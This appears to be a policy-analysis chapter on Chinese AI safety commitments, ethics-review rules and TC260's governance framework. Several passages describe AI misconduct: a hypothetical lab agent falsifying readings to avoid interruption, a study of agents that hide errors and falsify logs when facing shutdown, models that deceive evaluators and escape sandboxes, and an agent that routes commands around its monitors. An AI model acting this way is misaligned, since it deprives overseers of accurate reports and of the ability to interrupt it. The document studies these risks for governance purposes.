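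The sixth commitment changed most. The revision strengthened its promise on misuse, and signatories now promise to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) finds slightly more emphasis on frontier safety but notes that the text does not define these risks and no longer mentions agents or embodied AI. The revision also removed the phrase "uncontrollable elements", which was the only explicit reference to systems that people cannot control.

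### What companies have disclosed

CAICT followed up by asking signatories to send details of their safety teams and test datasets by March 15, 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). It pointed them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the companies explain how they evaluate dangerous capabilities.

The results appeared that July on a website run by CAICT and AIIA, with short summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found them fairly generic, with little detail on any one company. The site also listed five new signatories. Honor, Vivo and ZTE are best known for phones and telecoms equipment, and Sangfor and Qi An-Xin for cybersecurity, so the additions did little to extend the pledge among leading model developers.

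In April 2025, Alibaba published a safety report with a standards institute under MIIT. It describes tools that automatically generate attacks on Alibaba's models and filters that screen both questions and answers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) calls this rare transparency, but says that most of the practices are meant to comply with Chinese rules and that the report does not discuss catastrophic risks.

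01.AI had joined the Seoul commitments by February 2025 (MLex, 2025), and Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories in its newsletter covering early 2025. By October, AI Frontiers found that none of the three had fulfilled the commitments, while compliance elsewhere was "patchy".

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reached a similar result in late 2025, when it found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu (by then also called Z.ai). Of the three, only Zhipu had promised one, in Seoul. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published theirs, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). Shanghai AI Laboratory had published risk thresholds in July 2025, but these do not bind the companies.

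Zhipu reported having 20 to 30 full-time technical staff on safety and a written policy of promptly notifying the authorities if tests put a model above its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, which is not public. OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body in that situation. In Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), Zhipu also stated that it released the same version of its flagship model that it had tested.

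DeepSeek may be another such case. The South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company had evaluated its models for frontier risks and not published the results. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* (Chang and Hsiao) relays that report and describes the risks as threats to public safety and social stability, which could include dangerous capabilities, political content or both. The scope and date of the evaluation are unknown, and DeepSeek did not comment. Experts cited in the same article think the authorities' caution leads companies to keep such information confidential. If they are right, a lack of published results is weak evidence that a Chinese company does no testing. Without published results, outsiders also cannot credit a company for testing it may have done.

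AI Frontiers considered it notable that DeepSeek was absent from the second round of Chinese commitments in July 2025. A reader disputed this in a comment under the article, arguing that the new text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it carried out the first-round commitments. CnAISDA's text gives this argument some support, since it presents the framework as an initiative of the association's member research institutions and describes work with the signatory companies as the next step. DeepSeek's absence is therefore poor evidence that it had backed away from its earlier commitments.

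In autumn 2026, headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mentioned a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the use of Kimi for offensive hacking. Moonshot, which set the limits on Kimi, was not one of the pledge's original 17 signatories, so the pledge is not the only reason Chinese developers adopt safety measures.

A published framework can still be weak. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) judged that the American companies' frameworks "have weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who decides. It gave failing grades not only to DeepSeek but also to the French company Mistral and to xAI, which has a framework.

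### Unverifiable promises or a draft of later rules

The main objection to the Chinese pledges is that outsiders cannot check them. Companies choose their own baselines and need not publish them, and CAICT received the details while the public received summaries. CAICT's own tests only partly make up for this. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models, but ChinAI notes that CAICT has anonymised most of the safety test results it has reported.

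Singer replies that these pledges tend to come before regulation. He writes that AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials produced recommendations and the Joint Pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that this work became the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. CAICT also plans to use "testing and verification" (测试验证) to put the 2025 commitments into practice. In February 2026 it extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. Because CAICT collects companies' methods, tests their models and helps write standards, it is well placed to turn voluntary practices into expected ones.

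This is a good reason to take the pledges seriously as policy, but it does not resolve the complaint about verification. Singer's precedents also concern recommendation feeds and fake media, which the government already had strong reasons to regulate. The generative AI standard that ten of the signatories helped to draft took effect in November 2025. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample questions, marketed as a supplement to the standard, that test whether a model recognises human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power. Companies' experience can inform standards without making them better at preventing loss of control.

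MIIT's ongoing work on AI standards is a better test of Singer's argument. In the same month as the 2024 commitments, the ministry set up a committee on AI standards with a working group on safety and governance. Its draft plan of March 2025 includes standards on interpretability, risk classification and the safety of agents, which it expected to complete in two to three years. On that schedule, the standards on agents are due by early 2028.

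## Ethics review of AI research and products

While MIIT's standards are in preparation, China already has binding rules that let a committee stop an AI project before it begins. The rules originated in medicine. In late 2018, news broke that a Chinese scientist had created the world's first gene-edited babies. The following July, China announced a plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Committee, according to China Daily's *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech* (2019). The committee has since set up subcommittees on life sciences, medicine and AI (Caixin Global's *How China Is Sharpening Ethics Rules for Scientific Research* (2023)). It covers all of science and is separate from the expert committee that Xue Lan chairs.

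### The opinions of March 2022

In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on science and technology ethics, which gave the subject more political weight than MOST could have alone. The full text is in CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). Under the opinions, the national ethics committee, with MOST as its secretariat, would guide the system and list high-risk research. Universities, laboratories and companies would review their own projects. Possible punishments included an order to stop the research, recovery of funding and a temporary ban from government-funded work.

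The opinions left out most of the procedure, such as how many people sit on a committee and how quickly they must decide. *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (Gu, You and colleagues, 2023), a note from the law firm Han Kun, describes the ethics documents of this period as broad guidance with few workable rules. Institutions filled in the details themselves. Wuhan University cited the opinions when it created a 22-person ethics committee (*关于成立武汉大学学术伦理委员会的通知*, 2022). The committee had subcommittees for the humanities and social sciences, the natural sciences, and the life sciences and medicine, but not for AI.

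### The procedure of 2023

MOST issued the missing procedure jointly with nine other bodies, including the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission. The trial measures are dated September 7, 2023, and took effect that December. The Party's new Central Science and Technology Commission approved the text, according to MOST's notice of issue (2023). The measures apply to every field of research. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) is a full translation.

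An institution working in a field such as life sciences, medicine or AI must have a review committee if its research touches ethically sensitive areas. The rules do not define "sensitive". The committee needs at least seven members, including specialists in the technology, people with a background in ethics or law, and some from other institutions. An institution without a suitable committee must commission an outside one to do the review.

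Researchers first assess the ethical risk of their own project. They must apply for review if they use human participants, personal data or laboratory animals, or if the project may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. An AI project that uses no personal data will usually need review only because of such risks, so whether it is reviewed depends largely on its leader recognising them.

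The committee generally has 30 days to decide. It weighs the project's value against its risks and judges whether the emergency plan would work. For algorithms and models, it checks the design and use against principles that include reliability and controllability. At least five members must attend, and approval requires two-thirds of those present. The committee then normally reviews the project again within 12 months, and it can suspend or end the work.

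Riskier projects also need what Jiang (2023), in *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review*, calls a "second ethics review". Seven kinds of research are on the list for this. Four are in biology and medicine, such as basic research on altering the genes of human embryos. The other three are about AI, and cover research and development of:

- human–machine fusion systems (人机融合系统) that strongly affect people's subjective behaviour, emotions, or life and health
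- algorithm models, applications and systems with the ability to mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness
- automated decision-making systems with a high degree of autonomy (高度自主能力), for settings that carry risks to safety or personal health.

For the second review, a ministry or provincial authority appoints a panel with at least five experts in the field and others in areas such as ethics and law. Nobody from the original committee may take part. The panel checks whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, and two-thirds of all its members must vote to approve the project. It can ask the researchers for explanations but is not required to test the system. After approval, the institution registers the project on a national platform, and its committee normally checks the work at least every six months.

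Breaches include starting work without approval, going beyond what the committee approved, forging documents and skipping the second review. The measures set no fines and leave penalties to other laws, with civil or criminal liability in serious cases. The institution is the first to investigate its own staff, but if the institution or its leadership is under suspicion, the authority above it investigates.

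### The AI rules of 2026

In the 2023 reorganisation that weakened MOST, MIIT took over MOST's planning for high-tech industry, according to People's Daily's *重新组建科学技术部* (2023). This is probably why MIIT led work on the AI-specific ethics rules. It published a draft for comment in August 2025 in the name of eleven bodies (CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026)).

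The final text is the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial) (人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）). SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) dates its release to April 2, while Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which includes a full translation, gives April 3. The Chinese text in a bulletin from the Institute of Physics, CAS, gives March 20 as the date of issue, and under Article 37 the measures took effect that day, about two weeks before the public could read them.

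GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) lists ten signatories: MIIT, the NDRC, MOST, CAC, the ministries of education and agriculture, the National Health Commission, the central bank, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China Association for Science and Technology. No military body signed this time.

The measures do not mention the national ethics committee. In 2022 the committee was responsible for writing the list of high-risk research, but in 2023 MOST took over publishing it, and MIIT and MOST now jointly maintain the AI part. The committee became an advisory body to the Central Science and Technology Commission, according to China Policy's *Details of new central scitech commission revealed*. Control of the list has therefore moved from an ethics body to two ministries that mainly promote technology and industry.

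The procedure is mostly unchanged from 2023, and the same three AI items are on the list for second review. Committees must now include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Institutions can also send projects to new "service centres". A centre may carry out either the first or the second review of a project, but not both. The centres resemble the third-party reviewers in a model AI law that scholars proposed in March 2025, according to Concordia AI.

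The measures are less clear about who must have a committee. Geopolitechs and AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) both describe the measures as requiring one at every university, research institute and company that develops AI. But Article 9 directs institutions to set up committees in line with the 2023 measures, which require them only for ethically sensitive research. A company that considers its work routine could argue that it is exempt.

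**Controllability.** Under the measures, reviewers assess controllability by asking whether the model or system can cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference, whether users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation, and whether there is a plan for continuous monitoring and emergencies. All three questions concern control by operators. They are easier to check than the 2021 norms, which called for AI to be always under human control, but they leave out the right in those norms to suspend a system at any time. Legal 500 lists loss of human control over safety-critical applications among the concerns behind the measures, but the measures do not use the word *shikong* ("loss of control") or require reviewers to ask whether a system might resist intervention.

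The measures cover research and technical development as well as finished products, so a company could need approval for a model it never releases. Applicants must describe their algorithms, data sources and testing methods, and reviewers consider how the developers chose the training data and designed the model. The 2023 rules on generative AI are narrower, excluding research and development that the public cannot access.

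But the measures do not tie review to a threshold of computing power or capability, or to a particular point in a training run. If a model unexpectedly becomes good at hacking halfway through training, the project leader has a general duty to report the change in risk, and the committee then decides what to do.

### A university agent that runs laboratory equipment

Suppose a university chemistry group trains an open-weight language model to plan experiments and run pumps, heaters and pipetting robots overnight. A mistake could start a fire or release toxic gas, so the project poses a risk to life and health and the group leader should apply for review. The leader might not apply if they think of it as a software project.

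The application describes the training data, planned tests and intended use, assesses the risks of that use and includes an emergency plan. The university's committee then meets, but it may have no AI specialists if its structure is like Wuhan's in 2022. In that case, the university would have to add some or pay a service centre to do the review.

Next, the committee decides whether the project needs a second review. If the agent chooses reagents and temperatures by itself all night, it seems to fit the item on highly autonomous systems. If a student has to approve each step, the group could argue that the agent is not highly autonomous, even if the student approves the steps without reading them. The measures do not define "highly autonomous". A university directly under a central ministry would apply to that ministry, and other universities would apply to their province. With 30 days for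 each review, the group might wait about two months.

This process should catch many ordinary dangers. A chemist on the committee would ask what happens if a temperature sensor fails, and a lawyer would ask who is responsible overnight. The committee could refuse approval until the heaters have an automatic cut-off that does not depend on the agent.

It could easily miss a problem caused by the training. Suppose the group rewards the agent for finished experiments, and staff often interrupt a run when a reading looks strange. The agent might learn to report normal readings so that nobody interrupts. As in the hospital example, a working off switch is little help when staff can't see the fault. The logs that reviewers use to trace responsibility would still look complete.

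Chinese researchers have observed similar behaviour in tests. AI Safety in China summarises a paper from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile in which agents facing possible shutdown falsified logs and hid errors. Eight of the ten frontier models in the study misbehaved more than 65% of the time. In the test scenarios, an agent could finish its task only by doing something harmful, so the rate would probably be much lower in an ordinary laboratory. Still, a committee could not safely assume that an agent's own logs are accurate.

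A knowledgeable committee could ask the group to compare the agent's reports with readings from separate sensors. The measures allow this, since the application includes the testing methods and the committee can send a plan back for revision. But the first review happens before the group has trained anything, so the committee can only approve a plan for the test at that stage. The results would come later, perhaps at the six-month check.

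### Whether review could catch loss of control in a frontier model

The best argument for ethics review is that it can begin before training. Some of the incidents in TC260's framework happened during testing, so a rule that applies only at release would come too late for them. Ethics review also covers unreleased models and gives a committee the power to stop the work.

The second review is a weaker safeguard than it looks, mainly because of Article 26. A powerful chatbot would probably be on the list, since it can influence public opinion. But it may skip the second review if it is already subject to registration or filing under the rules for generative AI and those rules make ethics a condition. MIIT's science and technology department (2026), in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展*, explains that this exemption is meant to reduce the burden on companies. CAC runs the filing system, so a chatbot listed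 for its political influence could avoid the outside panel because CAC has already checked its content. A model kept for internal use would not qualify for the exemption, since it has no public service to file.

Geopolitechs writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, which would make the exemption less worrying. No article of the measures contains this requirement, so if it exists, it comes from another rule or from regulators' practice.

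The list's item on public opinion covers systems by what they can do, whatever they are for, although people often criticise this kind of rule for considering only how a system will be used. The list has no equivalent item for a model that can hack, deceive its testers or copy itself. The item on autonomous systems also depends on the setting. Its word for "safety", *anquan*, also means "security", so a strict reviewer could include an agent that works on computer networks. A developer could reply that a general-purpose model is not "for" any risky setting. The final text makes this reply easier because applicants now assess risks only from the expected application, whereas the draft also named misuse and abuse.

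Another problem is that developers largely review themselves. The committee must be able to work independently, but the company sets it up and pays for it, and the committee also decides whether a project is on the list for second review. Geopolitechs compares the system to the regulation of medicines, which is fair for the repeated checks. But a drug company has to show its trial results to an outside regulator before it can sell a drug, while an AI developer may never show its results to an outside panel if its own committee decides that the project is not on the list.

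Ethics reviewers' expertise may improve. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a standards body under MIIT, plan standards on risk assessment, review procedures and the skills reviewers need. CAICT may also set up a service centre. It already tests models for frontier risks, so its staff might ask better questions than a typical company committee. CESI also has some contact with the debate on more extreme risks, since its researcher Fan Kefeng is listed as a contributor to a Fudan University report on the ethics of superintelligence (Yang and colleagues, 2026, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*).

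So far, though, officials have mostly talked about other dangers. MIIT's explanation of the measures mentions algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes. In May 2026 the ministry launched a pilot programme for ethics review in provinces that host national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) names the risks as discrimination and emotional dependence. Reviewers who learn the job in this programme will probably look for those problems first.

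On present evidence, a committee is much more likely to stop a project with a poor emergency plan than a frontier model that hides its abilities. MIIT and MOST could close the gap in the list fairly easily, because Article 21 lets them change the list as needed. They could require outside review of any model above a certain level of hacking ability or autonomy without rewriting the measures.

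## The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, TC260's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework has addressed the possibility that an AI system might resist the people who run it. Reviewers under the ethics measures do not have to consider this possibility. The committee has published a new version of the framework every September, each organized around classes of risk and their countermeasures, so the three versions are the best public record of how official Chinese thinking about loss of control has changed.

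### Authors and legal status

TC260 published version 1.0 of the framework on September 9, 2024, with its own English translation. It was meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 proposals to other governments, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). TC260 published version 2.0 on September 15, 2025, jointly with the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT-CC. Both bodies work under CAC. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements, along with research laboratories, universities and the most influential technical organisations close to the government. Version 3.0 has only TC260's name on the cover, though companies and research institutes again took part under CAC's guidance.

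State media can make the document sound more authoritative than it is. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) says "the Chinese government" drafted version 2.0 with help from institutions and leading companies. More accurately, a standards committee and the experts around it produced the document with the main internet regulator's approval. The companies know the technology well, but they also have a reason to prefer guidance that they can already meet.

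The framework is voluntary. In the China Daily interview *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, says regulators may still use version 3.0 as a benchmark when they oversee AI products. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster.

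### From a future scenario to reported behaviour

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published by | TC260 | TC260 and CNCERT-CC | TC260 |
| Principle on loss of control | None | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" | The same, now with agents named first |
| Main classes of risk | Inherent and application risks; accounts differ on a third class | Inherent, application and derivative risks | The same three |
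| How AI might escape control | A future AI gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Existing models break rules, deceive testers or refuse instructions; loss of human control is also still a derivative risk |
| Grading of risk | None | Five levels | Grading by the same factors as in 2.0 |

Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology itself, such as biased data or a model that makes things up. Application risks come from how people use it. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment and ethics.

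According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, TC260 wrote in version 1.0 that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources by itself, replicates, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists this scenario among version 1.0's derivative risks, as an extreme case alongside job losses and the electricity use of data centres. Wen, however, says that derivative risks were added only in version 2.0. Version 1.0 probably included the scenario without having a separate class for derivative risks.

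Opinions on version 1.0 also varied. Geopolitechs says it works more like a "declaration" of goals and principles, while Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* credits it with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". Both can be right. Version 1.0 gave little advice on what to do about an AI that seeks power, but mentioning the risk was a large step, since the State Council's 2017 plan and the expert committee's two documents do not mention it.

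Version 2.0 made the scenario more specific by describing an AI that might go through a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence and only then start to gather resources and seek power. Safety tests run before the leap would reveal little about the system after it. TC260 also added a fifth principle, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control (可信应用、防范失控). An expert commentary on CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development, and referred to a possible scenario of "AI breaking loose".

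The countermeasures in version 2.0 are mostly ways to keep a human in charge. An appendix on trustworthy AI begins with a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, TC260 proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control", where a circuit breaker halts a system when something goes badly wrong. These measures are sensible for a system that malfunctions, but they have the same weakness as the right to suspend in the 2021 norms, because a system that can edit its own shutdown software might disable them.

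TC260 wanted developers to keep sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training data. But it warned that terrorists could get such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. Filtering the training data alone would not prevent this. Sheehan and Singer are similarly unimpressed by the main remedy for risks from open-source models, a call to better assess how flaws spread from a base model to the products others build on it. They still regard the section on open-source risks as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

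Version 3.0 treats the problem as a current one. TC260 lists a model's "behaviour departing from expectations" (行为偏离预期) under inherent risks. To finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around security measures. It may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 takes its examples from industry reports and does not name the models or their developers.

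TC260 thinks that such behaviour challenges people's control of a running system, their ability to interrupt it (可中断性), and the validity of safety tests. Neither the 2021 norms nor the ethics measures deal with a system that resists interruption or behaves differently in a test.

Claims about reported behaviour are also easier to check than the 2024 scenario of a self-aware AI, which nobody could test. A laboratory can test whether a particular model interferes with its own shutdown, and a regulator could ask to see the results.

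Public events probably influenced the new version of the framework. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, researchers reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. The Straits Times describes the sandbox as the British AI Security Institute's, while *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) attributes the finding to Frontier Security, an American company. TC260 had already been working on loss of control for two years, so the incidents cannot explain its interest in the subject, but they may explain why the new version treats loss of control as a fault in existing models.

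### Self-improving AI and autonomous cyberattacks

The strongest passage on frontier AI is in the preface to version 3.0. TC260 writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势), in which models and algorithms learn and optimise by themselves and recursively improve. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI helps build a better AI, which then does the same, possibly faster each time. TC260 calls for "attention and vigilance", in Thorbecke's translation, about whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

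TC260 states the trend as a fact but doesn't predict where it will lead. It treats the process as a danger in itself, even though it might produce the human-level machines the State Council wanted in 2017. The preface doesn't suggest a limit on the process, such as a ban on AI systems that train their successors without supervision. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thorbecke cites, argues that Chinese work on self-improvement is further along than many Westerners realise, partly because Chinese researchers use other terms for it. If Qian is right, the passage may also be about research inside China.

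TC260 also wants people to "actively study" consensus norms for responding to catastrophic risks from AI (积极研究应对人工智能灾难性风险的共识性准则). This cautious wording implies that catastrophic risk is real enough to need shared norms, but commits nobody to adopting any. TC260 does not specify whose consensus it means, but other countries are probably included, since Principle 1.5 separately calls for international consensus on governance.

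Version 3.0 covers cyberattacks in more detail than any other frontier risk. AI lowers the skill an attacker needs, since a person can order a complex attack in ordinary language. Traditional defences rely on fixed rules and samples of known attacks, so they may fail against attacks that adapt. The third danger is an "autonomous" attack, where no human intends harm but an agent with a legitimate task oversteps its rules, forms an intention to attack and carries the attack out. TC260 thinks that, in a severe case, this could cause a large cyber incident without warning.

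Developers give an agent access to networks, files and programs to make it useful. If the limits on its behaviour, the sandbox and the live monitoring are all too weak, faulty reasoning leads directly to action. For example, an agent that decides the quickest route to its goal is through someone else's server can access that server, whereas a chatbot that reasons badly only produces bad text.

TC260 also worries about attackers in other countries, warning that uneven progress in AI will upset the balance of power in cyberspace. On September 13, the day before the release, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. The cyber section therefore covers two fears. One is that an AI system may attack without orders, a concern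 the United States could share. The other is that a rival with better AI, namely the United States, may attack on purpose.

### Development first, and export controls as a safety risk

In an awkward sentence introducing the principles in version 3.0, TC260 gives equal weight to development and safety, but calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and effective prevention of safety risks the "starting point and end goal" (出发点和落脚点). These phrases do not settle what a company should do when the aims conflict, for example if it discovers a week before launch that its model evades shutdown.

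Principle 1.1 partly explains how to balance development and safety. Regulators should be tolerant towards research and new uses, and let companies make and correct mistakes in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials. But they should act promptly on risks to the public's rights and interests, national security or "human survival and development". This probably means that development comes first until a serious danger appears, and then safety does. The rule is hard to apply, though, because companies don't know how serious a danger has to be.

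Some in Chinese industry interpret the priority on development differently. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies talk about, and suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up to "feel the risks". His view is hard to reconcile with that of TC260, which treats models that evade control as an existing problem, regardless of who built them.

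The other tension concerns foreign export controls. TC260 blames them for supply cut-offs, which it classes as an inherent risk alongside hallucinations, poisoned data and models that deceive their testers. It also accuses the countries responsible of malice, which is a diplomatic complaint. A shortage of chips does not make a model behave dangerously, so including supply cut-offs mainly makes sense if *anquan* means security of supply. There is a narrower technical case for including them, because TC260 also mentions software, tools and services, and a company that loses access to updates may be unable to fix vulnerabilities.

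An American official who wanted to use the framework as a shared list of dangers would therefore find US policy on it. China has also begun to use AI export controls itself, and Concordia AI led its October 29, 2026 newsletter with them.

TC260's treatment of open and closed models has a milder national slant. TC260 criticises the safety mechanisms of closed models because one company designs them, outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adjust them. Its criticism of open-source models is that anyone can remove or weaken the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. Both criticisms are accurate, but the first applies mostly to the leading American products, and Chinese companies use much the same argument to promote their own open-weight models. After the July break-in, Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, because more tightly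 restricted American models had been less useful.

### The formula from Xi's speech

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", in the English version that MIRI quotes. Their aims were to strengthen the line of security, prevent abuse and malicious use, and keep AI under human control. Two months later, TC260 listed the same four items in the same order in principle 1.5, followed by the same three aims. The match is so close that TC260's drafters almost certainly copied the speech or a text it drew on.

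The borrowing is good evidence that the top leadership supports the principle. An official who wants money or staff for work on loss of control can now cite the general secretary. Because of the borrowing, the speech and the framework are not independent signs of concern, at least where their wording is the same.

But TC260 had already included the principle on preventing loss of control in version 2.0, ten months before Xi's speech, so it did not get its interest in the subject from him. Xi also spoke of "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), which are two of the framework's three risk classes (this section translates the second as "derivative"). His speechwriters may have taken the pair from TC260, or both may have used terms already common among Chinese officials.

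The match also proves little about what Xi fears. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* called the speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI specifically, but doubted that it showed concern about alignment as AI safety researchers understand it, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. TC260 is clearer than Xi on this point, writing that a model fails to internalise safety rules when "safety alignment" (安全对齐) in training is inadequate. In the same document, it also warns that false or biased training data can harm a model's alignment with "values" and lead to illegal output, which is closer to the older concern with content. Both meanings are now in official use, and a general statement by a leader could refer to either.

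### Grading an agent for a city's water supply

Version 2.0 introduced five risk levels, based on where and how widely people use an AI system and how intelligent it is. In version 3.0, TC260 keeps these three factors and wants countermeasures to match the risk level.

Suppose a water company with three million customers uses an AI agent to manage its pipes. The agent reads pressure sensors, orders parts and books repair crews. At night it can open and close valves without asking anyone.

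The setting is serious, since a bad decision could cut off a hospital's water or let dirty water into the mains. The agent is fairly intelligent, because it plans several days ahead and uses other software, but it does only one kind of work. Its scale is moderate because it serves one city. The second-highest level seems about right. The same agent would probably belong in the highest level if it ran the water supply of ten provinces. The company could argue for a lower level if an engineer had to approve every valve movement, though this would add little protection if the engineer approved everything without checking.

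Another official could reasonably reach a different result. Sheehan and Singer call the system in version 2.0 high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and note that regulators in each sector are meant to adapt it. The water regulator would have to decide how much each factor counts.

The grade only determines how much care the agent needs. For what to look for, the company could turn to the four groups of agent risks in version 3.0:

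- **Identity and permissions.** Someone steals the agent's login, or the company gives it access to the billing system when it only needs the valves.
- **Reasoning and planning.** The agent misunderstands "keep the pressure stable" and closes off a district with leaking pipes.
- **Tools.** A weather service that the agent consults returns false data, and it prepares for a flood that isn't coming.
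- **Memory.** An attacker plants a false repair record, and the agent relies on it for months.

An attacker, a design flaw or a change in the surroundings could cause most of these risks, but the risk of behaviour departing from expectations can arise even when everything else works. If the agent finds that engineers keep overriding its plans, it might send its commands by a route they do not monitor, even though no outsider has tampered with anything and the pressure readings are excellent.

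The three factors work less well for a frontier model that a laboratory is still testing. The model has no customers and no field of use, so it would score low on two of the three factors, however capable it was. Yet some of the escapes that worry TC260 took place during tests. The system will rate such a model as high-risk if the highest factor sets the grade, but it may not if regulators average the factors. Red lines like those Shanghai AI Laboratory has published avoid this problem because they apply to what a model can do, whether or not anyone uses it yet.

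### How seriously to take the framework

Analysts disagree about whom TC260 is writing for, which affects how much its words reveal. Thorbecke notes that version 3.0 also came out in English and concludes that it was "clearly aimed for Western audiences". If so, it could be mainly diplomacy. But the first two versions also had official English translations. The release date was probably routine rather than chosen for the meeting between Xi and Trump due later that month, since TC260 has released every version during China's annual cybersecurity week.

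Sheehan and Singer reached the opposite conclusion about version 2.0. They pointed out that it appeared at a domestic event even though the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later, and that China used the UN meetings to promote a different initiative, on spreading AI through other economies. More importantly, the first version had already led to domestic standards. They think TC260 writes mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, and that the framework gives foreign readers an example of a "Chinese approach" but no basis for any specific agreement. The record fits their view better, and accusations of malice against "certain countries" would also be unlikely in a text meant to reassure Americans.

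The appendices of version 3.0 also look like working documents for people in China. The appendix on managing risks from agents is by far the longest, at about nine pages in Chinese, compared with about two for the whole section on derivative risks. Separate guidelines address model developers, application developers, operators and users.

Version 2.0 of the framework covers nearly thirty risks, but Sheehan and Singer expect political content to remain the main reason for binding rules. In 2025, they concluded that Chinese leaders gave development more weight than risk in both words and actions. In May 2026, an analyst in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that before Anthropic announced its Mythos model, AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but the government was still undecided. He treated the announcement as a possible turning point.

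The September release did not mean that China supported slowing AI development. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" with Chinese cooperation, China rejected the idea, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). An analyst at the research company Omdia told the outlet that China sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability". That position is consistent with the framework, which names development as the first priority. The warning about self-acceleration is more credible because it is inconvenient for a government that has just refused to slow down.

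Officials' remarks about testing suggest that practical effort will focus on security and safeguards. Wang Zhiwei, of CAC's data and technology centre, said China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards, state media outlet 央广网 reported. He did not mention tests for deception or resistance to shutdown. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a three-layer system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Outside verification would improve on the industry pledges, whose signatories mostly assess themselves, but it would do little about loss of control unless tests for deception and resistance to shutdown were added.

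### Standards and law since the first version

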